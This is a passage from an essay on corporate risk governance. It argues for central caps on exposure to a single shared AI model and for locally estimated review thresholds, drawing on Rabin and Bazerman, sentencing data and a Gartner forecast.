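Rabin and Bazerman make the best case for central control. They argue that a company should have one attitude to risk, because its shareholders receive the combined result of all its decisions. In one of their examples, a manager turns down a certain profit of $70 million for an even chance of $64 million or $78 million. She then rejects an investment with an even chance of gaining $10 million or losing $6 million. If she had made the opposite choice each time, the company would have had an even chance of $64 million or $80 million, so its worst result would have been the same and its best $2 million higher.

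The same thing can happen when sales makes one decision and legal makes the other. Rabin and Bazerman therefore want leaders to audit attitudes to risk across the company and to have every function maximise expected value for all but the largest risks. They make exceptions for losses that could destroy the company and for risks that tend to cause losses at the same time.

The second exception matters a great deal for AI. Their argument relies on good and bad results cancelling out over many independent decisions. If marketing, finance and legal all use the same model, one fault could cause errors in all three on the same day. No department can see that risk from its own figures, so central management has to cap the company's total exposure to one model.

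Central guidance may also need some binding force. strategy+business recounts that American judges' sentences became much more consistent after a 1984 law led to mandatory sentencing ranges. The Supreme Court made the ranges advisory in 2005, and the disparity between judges doubled.

The case for local control is that head office can't easily learn details such as how long an accountant takes to check an invoice, or that one supplier always refunds duplicates. Head office may also find one rule for everything easier to enforce. The research firm Gartner warns that uniform controls restrict simple agents too much, which tempts employees to build their own in secret, and leave more autonomous agents too free. It predicts that by 2027, 40% of large organisations will demote or shut down autonomous agents because of governance gaps they discovered only after something went wrong (IT-Online,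 2026). The 40% figure is a forecast, but the argument about uniform controls is sound.

The break-even rule suggests how to divide the work of setting thresholds. Each function can estimate its own error rates, review costs and catch rates, because it has the records. Central management can decide how cautious the company should be and require every function to count losses to customers and other functions. The formula then gives the threshold. A function that wants a different threshold should have to write down the reason, such as 20,000 labels that nobody can undo.
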